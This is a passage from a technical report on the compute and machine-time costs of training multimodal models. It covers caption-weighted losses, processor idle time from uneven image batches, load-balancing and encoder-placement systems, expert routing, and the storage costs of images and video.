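Chen, Peng and colleagues tested PRIOR on a model with a ready-made encoder, where they trained only the connector, and on an encoder-free model with eight billion parameters. After 5,000 training steps, PRIOR's average scores were 18.6% higher than the ordinary loss's for the first model and 7.9% higher for the second. Gains were uneven for the encoder-free model, whose best score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, was 15.4 with PRIOR and 16.0 with the ordinary loss.

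The method adds nothing to the backbone's compute, but scoring the captions takes compute of its own. Running the eight-billion-parameter text-only model from the experiments over the 50 billion caption tokens in the example would take 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 15% of the compute for training on the pictures at 256 tokens each. After merging the pictures down to 64 tokens, the same scoring would add 39%. A smaller text-only model would need less compute, but someone would have to test whether it chooses the weights equally well.

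PRIOR's weights can't distinguish words that describe the image from words that are just hard to predict from the preceding text. The price of a house, for example, gets a high weight because it is hard to predict, even though no photograph of the house shows it. Machine-written captions mainly describe what is in the picture, so they contain fewer such details, and PRIOR may improve training on them less. The experiments used about 2.6 million image-text pairs, far fewer than a pre-training run uses, and began with models already trained on language.

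## Machine time lost to uneven batches and data handling

Developers pay for processor time whether the processors are calculating or waiting, but a FLOP count leaves out the waiting. Images add a lot of waiting because they make the work hard to divide evenly among processors and require much more storage and loading than text.

### Why one slow processor holds up the rest

Large training runs use data parallelism. Each graphics processor (GPU), or small group of GPUs, holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. The copies then add up their results and all make the same update, so every copy has to wait for the slowest one.

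Text is easy to divide evenly among processors. The Korean internet company Naver packs whole examples into sequences of 8,192 tokens and fills 99.4% of the positions, so each processor has nearly the same amount of work.

When a model trains on images, the backbone's work still depends on the total number of tokens, but the encoder's work depends only on the number of image tokens. NAVER's *Speed and cost* (2026) compares two full sequences, one with 3,000 image tokens and one with 500. The encoder's forward pass took 900 milliseconds on the first and 200 on the second. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so the gap reaches about 2.1 seconds by the end of the step.

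Suppose four processors each have one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which takes 3 seconds in the backbone. Each picture becomes 256 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds in the encoder for the forward and backward passes, which is close to Naver's measurements.

| Processor | Pictures | Backbone (s) | Encoder (s) | Total work (s) | Idle (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
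| C | 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 12 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0 |

The step lasts 5.4 seconds, and the processors are idle for 4.8 of their combined 21.6 seconds, or 22%. With six pictures on each processor, the same FLOPs would take 4.2 seconds, raising throughput by 29%.

With a larger backbone that takes 10 seconds per sequence, the idle share would fall to about 10%. Merging image tokens after the encoder raises the idle share, because more pictures then fit into each sequence. An encoder-free model avoids this problem.

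Real data can be more uneven than the example. *DIP* (2025) reports that LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, averages 16.4 text tokens per picture, while the illustrated documents in OBELICS range from 0.4 to 3,115. At 169 tokens per picture, a sequence of 8,192 tokens would hold 44 pictures from LAION-2B but only two or three from the OBELICS documents with the most text per picture.

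The risk of a slow step also grows with the number of processors. If one sequence in a hundred is very heavy, four processors have a 4% chance of receiving at least one, and 1,024 processors are almost certain to. In NAVER's simulations, based on measured data, waiting rose from 50% to nearly 80% of training time as models and clusters grew.

### Sharing out the pictures

Naver first tried limiting the number of image tokens in each sequence. Most of its multimodal examples contain pictures, so sequences reached the image limit before they were full, and the share of positions holding real data fell from 99% to 66%. The same data would then need 1.5 times as many sequences and 1.5 times as much computation in the backbone.

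The company's solution was to leave the sequences as they were and let processors swap them:

1. Before each update, every processor tells the others how many image tokens its sequences contain. This takes only kilobytes of traffic.
2. Every processor uses the same rule to work out an even division, then looks for the version that moves the least data.
3. The processors exchange sequences in the background while they calculate the previous ones.

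The update sums the results from all the sequences, so it doesn't matter which processor handles which sequence. Naver confirmed that the loss curves matched.

On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, packing and swapping raised throughput by 13.3%, but by only 1.7% when processors had to stop and wait for the swap. Adding faster storage, encoder improvements and other changes brought the total gain to 50.2%, so the changes other than packing and swapping raised throughput by a factor of about 1.33.

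A 13.3% throughput gain cuts machine time by 11.7%. NAVER estimates that the 7.38 million GPU-hours Meta used to pre-train its Llama 4 models would cost $18.5 million to $22 million to rent. Cutting that bill by 11.7% would save $2.2 million to $2.6 million.

The measured gain is hard to reconcile with the simulations, because if waiting took half of the training time, removing it would double throughput. The swaps may leave much of the waiting in place, or the simulations may overestimate the waiting time for this model. Naver expects the gain to shrink as backbones grow, because the encoder's share of the work falls.

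ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moves individual pictures between processors instead of whole sequences. According to *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the company takes pictures in order of the FLOPs they need, largest first, and gives each one to the processor with the least work so far. It does this within groups of 128 to 256 processors to limit data traffic.

*MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later ByteDance system that also balances pictures within groups, then returns the encoded results to the processors that need them for the backbone. Larger groups raised throughput by up to a third, but the exchange took 738 milliseconds in a group of 128. Switching off all balancing, including the part that divides the backbone's work, cut throughput by 50.7% with a 12-billion-parameter backbone and by 45.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The encoders had 1 billion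 and 2.4 billion parameters, and the data had seven image samples for every three text samples, so a model with a small encoder and few pictures would probably lose less.

### Where the encoder runs

A large backbone does not fit on one processor, so developers often split its layers into stages on different processors, with each stage passing its results to the next. The simplest way to add vision is to put the encoder in the first stage. When a batch has many pictures, that stage falls behind and the others wait. In a 128-processor test of this arrangement, Xue and colleagues found that throughput varied by a factor of 2.84 across workloads, and the system sometimes ran out of memory.

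*DistTrain* (2024) proposed training the encoder and backbone on separate processors. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also separates them, running the encoders for each kind of data as independent services on their own machines, according to *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026).

It is hard to choose how many processors each part should get. Suppose a developer gives 20 processors to the encoder and 80 to the backbone, and both parts finish together. If the number of pictures doubles while the backbone's work stays the same, the backbone processors wait half of the time, so 40% of total capacity is idle. If the number of pictures halves instead, the encoder processors wait half of the time, and 10% of capacity is idle.

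Jang and Chowdhury (2026), in *Addressing Variable Heterogeneity in Distributed Multimodal Training with Entrain*, argue that a fixed split of processors between encoder and backbone can work because the ratio of their workloads evens out over large batches. When they based the split of 16 processors on single examples, it ranged from 10:6 to 6:10. With 64 examples or more, it was always 8:8. Their system also evens out the work within a batch by letting the backbone process some examples slightly later than the encoder does. Throughput was up to 1.40 times that of *DistTrain* and *DIP*. However, the backbones had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers used 16 processors to emulate 64.

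The averages stay stable only if the data mixture stays the same, and ByteDance changes its mixtures during training. One run used equal parts images and text for the first 10 billion tokens, then gradually shifted to 13% images, 74% audio and 13% text. A split of processors between encoders and backbone chosen at the start would no longer have suited the data by the end. Xue and colleagues put encoders on all the processors alongside the backbone, so each processor can divide its time as the mixture changes. Their system achieved 1.27 to 7.57 times the throughput of four others. The advantage grew with the share of image samples, because some of the other systems slowed sharply or ran out of memory, so developers with a modest share of images should expect a gain nearer the lower end.

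A buffer can also absorb the variation. *FlowTrain* (Jiang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoder and backbone on separate processors but connects them through a shared pool of memory. The encoder writes its results there and moves on to the next pictures, and the backbone reads the results when it is ready.

Utilisation is the share of a processor's maximum FLOPs that goes into the model's calculations. With a 72-billion-parameter model on 256 processors, FlowTrain reached 52.9% utilisation, compared with 31.2% for Megatron-LM, a widely used training system that treats the encoder as part of the backbone. The same number of FLOPs would therefore take 1.7 times as long on Megatron-LM. With a 32-billion-parameter model, utilisation was on average 18.7 percentage points below text-only training for Megatron-LM, 12.1 for DistTrain and 5.0 for FlowTrain.

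The encoder was frozen in these tests. If it were also being trained, it would have to keep its intermediate results until the backbone sent back the error. The two parts would then depend on each other again, so the gain could be smaller.

*Heterogeneous Parallelism for Multimodal Large Language Model Training* (Karnati, Jafari and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compares running the two parts of a model on shared or separate processors with a carefully tuned conventional setup. Sharing processors but dividing the work differently for each part raised speed per processor by up to 49.3% with sequences of 64,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, most gains were between 11% and 22%, and a few setups gained nothing.

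Running the encoder on separate processors raised total throughput by up to 13.0%, or 9.6% per processor. With a 120-billion-parameter backbone, this worked better than sharing processors only when the encoder had at least 6 billion parameters. Kimi K3's encoder has 401 million, so sharing looks like the better choice for an encoder of that size.

### Moving tokens between experts

In a large mixture of experts, the experts sit on different processors, and a router sends each token to the experts it picks. The router tends to pick different experts for image and text tokens, so a batch with an unusual share of images can overload some processors even when every sequence has the same length. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) shows that ordinary training can hide this problem, because the differences in routing cancel out near the training mixture and the imbalance appears when the mixture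 changes. The paper's method narrows the gap between how the two kinds of token are routed, which reduced the imbalance with little change in average accuracy.

Putting experts that prefer the same kind of data on the same processor can reduce communication between processors. Bo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, trained models to group their experts this way. Communication fell by 56.1% and throughput rose by 12.3%.

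Both figures come from running finished models, not from training them. The researchers, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used two processors linked by 10-gigabit Ethernet, a typical setup for a self-driving car. On one test, the share of image tokens that had to cross the link as the model read a prompt fell from 97.7% to 15.0%, but the share of text tokens stayed above 99%.

The gain in training could be smaller. The NVIDIA cluster in the placement tests has a 400-gigabit link for each processor, 40 times as fast, so traffic between experts should take a smaller share of the time. Grouping experts by data type could also spread the work less evenly, because the processors that hold the image experts would have extra work whenever a batch contained many pictures.

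### Reading, decoding and storing

A 50-token caption takes up about 200 bytes. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with one byte for each of its three colour values, takes up 150,528 bytes, about 750 times as much. For a billion captioned pictures, that is 200 gigabytes of text and 150 terabytes of pixels, or 600 terabytes at 448 × 448. Compressed formats such as JPEG make the files on disk much smaller, but the CPUs that feed the GPUs then have to decompress and resize every picture, and the GPUs sit idle whenever the CPUs fall behind.

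To speed up reading, NAVER has each GPU read its own run of consecutive files, with no duplicates. Which GPU gets the most pictures is therefore left to chance, which adds to the imbalance that the swaps must correct. ByteDance's loader keeps several processors from reading the same examples from storage, and it discards the pictures a GPU doesn't need before copying the rest into that GPU's memory, according to *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*.

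Loading data can also cause delays outside the training step. Xue and colleagues regularly saved their data loaders' progress so that a run could resume after a failure. They could not skip this, because one of their production runs restarted 59 times. With sequences of 512,000 tokens, saving took 6 to 20 minutes, and the whole run waited for the slowest loader. Saving in the background cut the delay to about 0.8 seconds.

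A developer with a frozen encoder could run it once and store the results, which would remove the encoder and its imbalance from the training run. But for each picture, 256 vectors of 1,100 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up 563 kilobytes, nearly four times the size of the decoded 224-pixel picture. A billion pictures would need 563 terabytes, and the developer would have to run the encoder again for every new resolution.

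Video takes far more space. In a June 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He, who worked on xAI's video generator Grok Imagine, roughly estimated that a billion videos of 5 megabytes each take up 5 petabytes. The compressed versions the model trains on need about as much again. One of the hosts looked up Amazon's prices during the interview and found that storing 5 petabytes costs about $100,000 a month and transferring them out once costs about $230,000. He put the total for storage and transfers at "a few millions per month", before the cost of GPUs.

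This is one person's estimate for training video generators, not xAI's actual bill. It also depends heavily on how often the developer moves the data. Storing 10 petabytes would cost about $200,000 a month, so the developer would have to move 5 petabytes about eight times a month to reach $2 million. A developer who keeps the data next to the GPUs would avoid the transfer fees. Pictures cost much less to store. A billion of them at 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes and cost about $2,000 a month at the same price.
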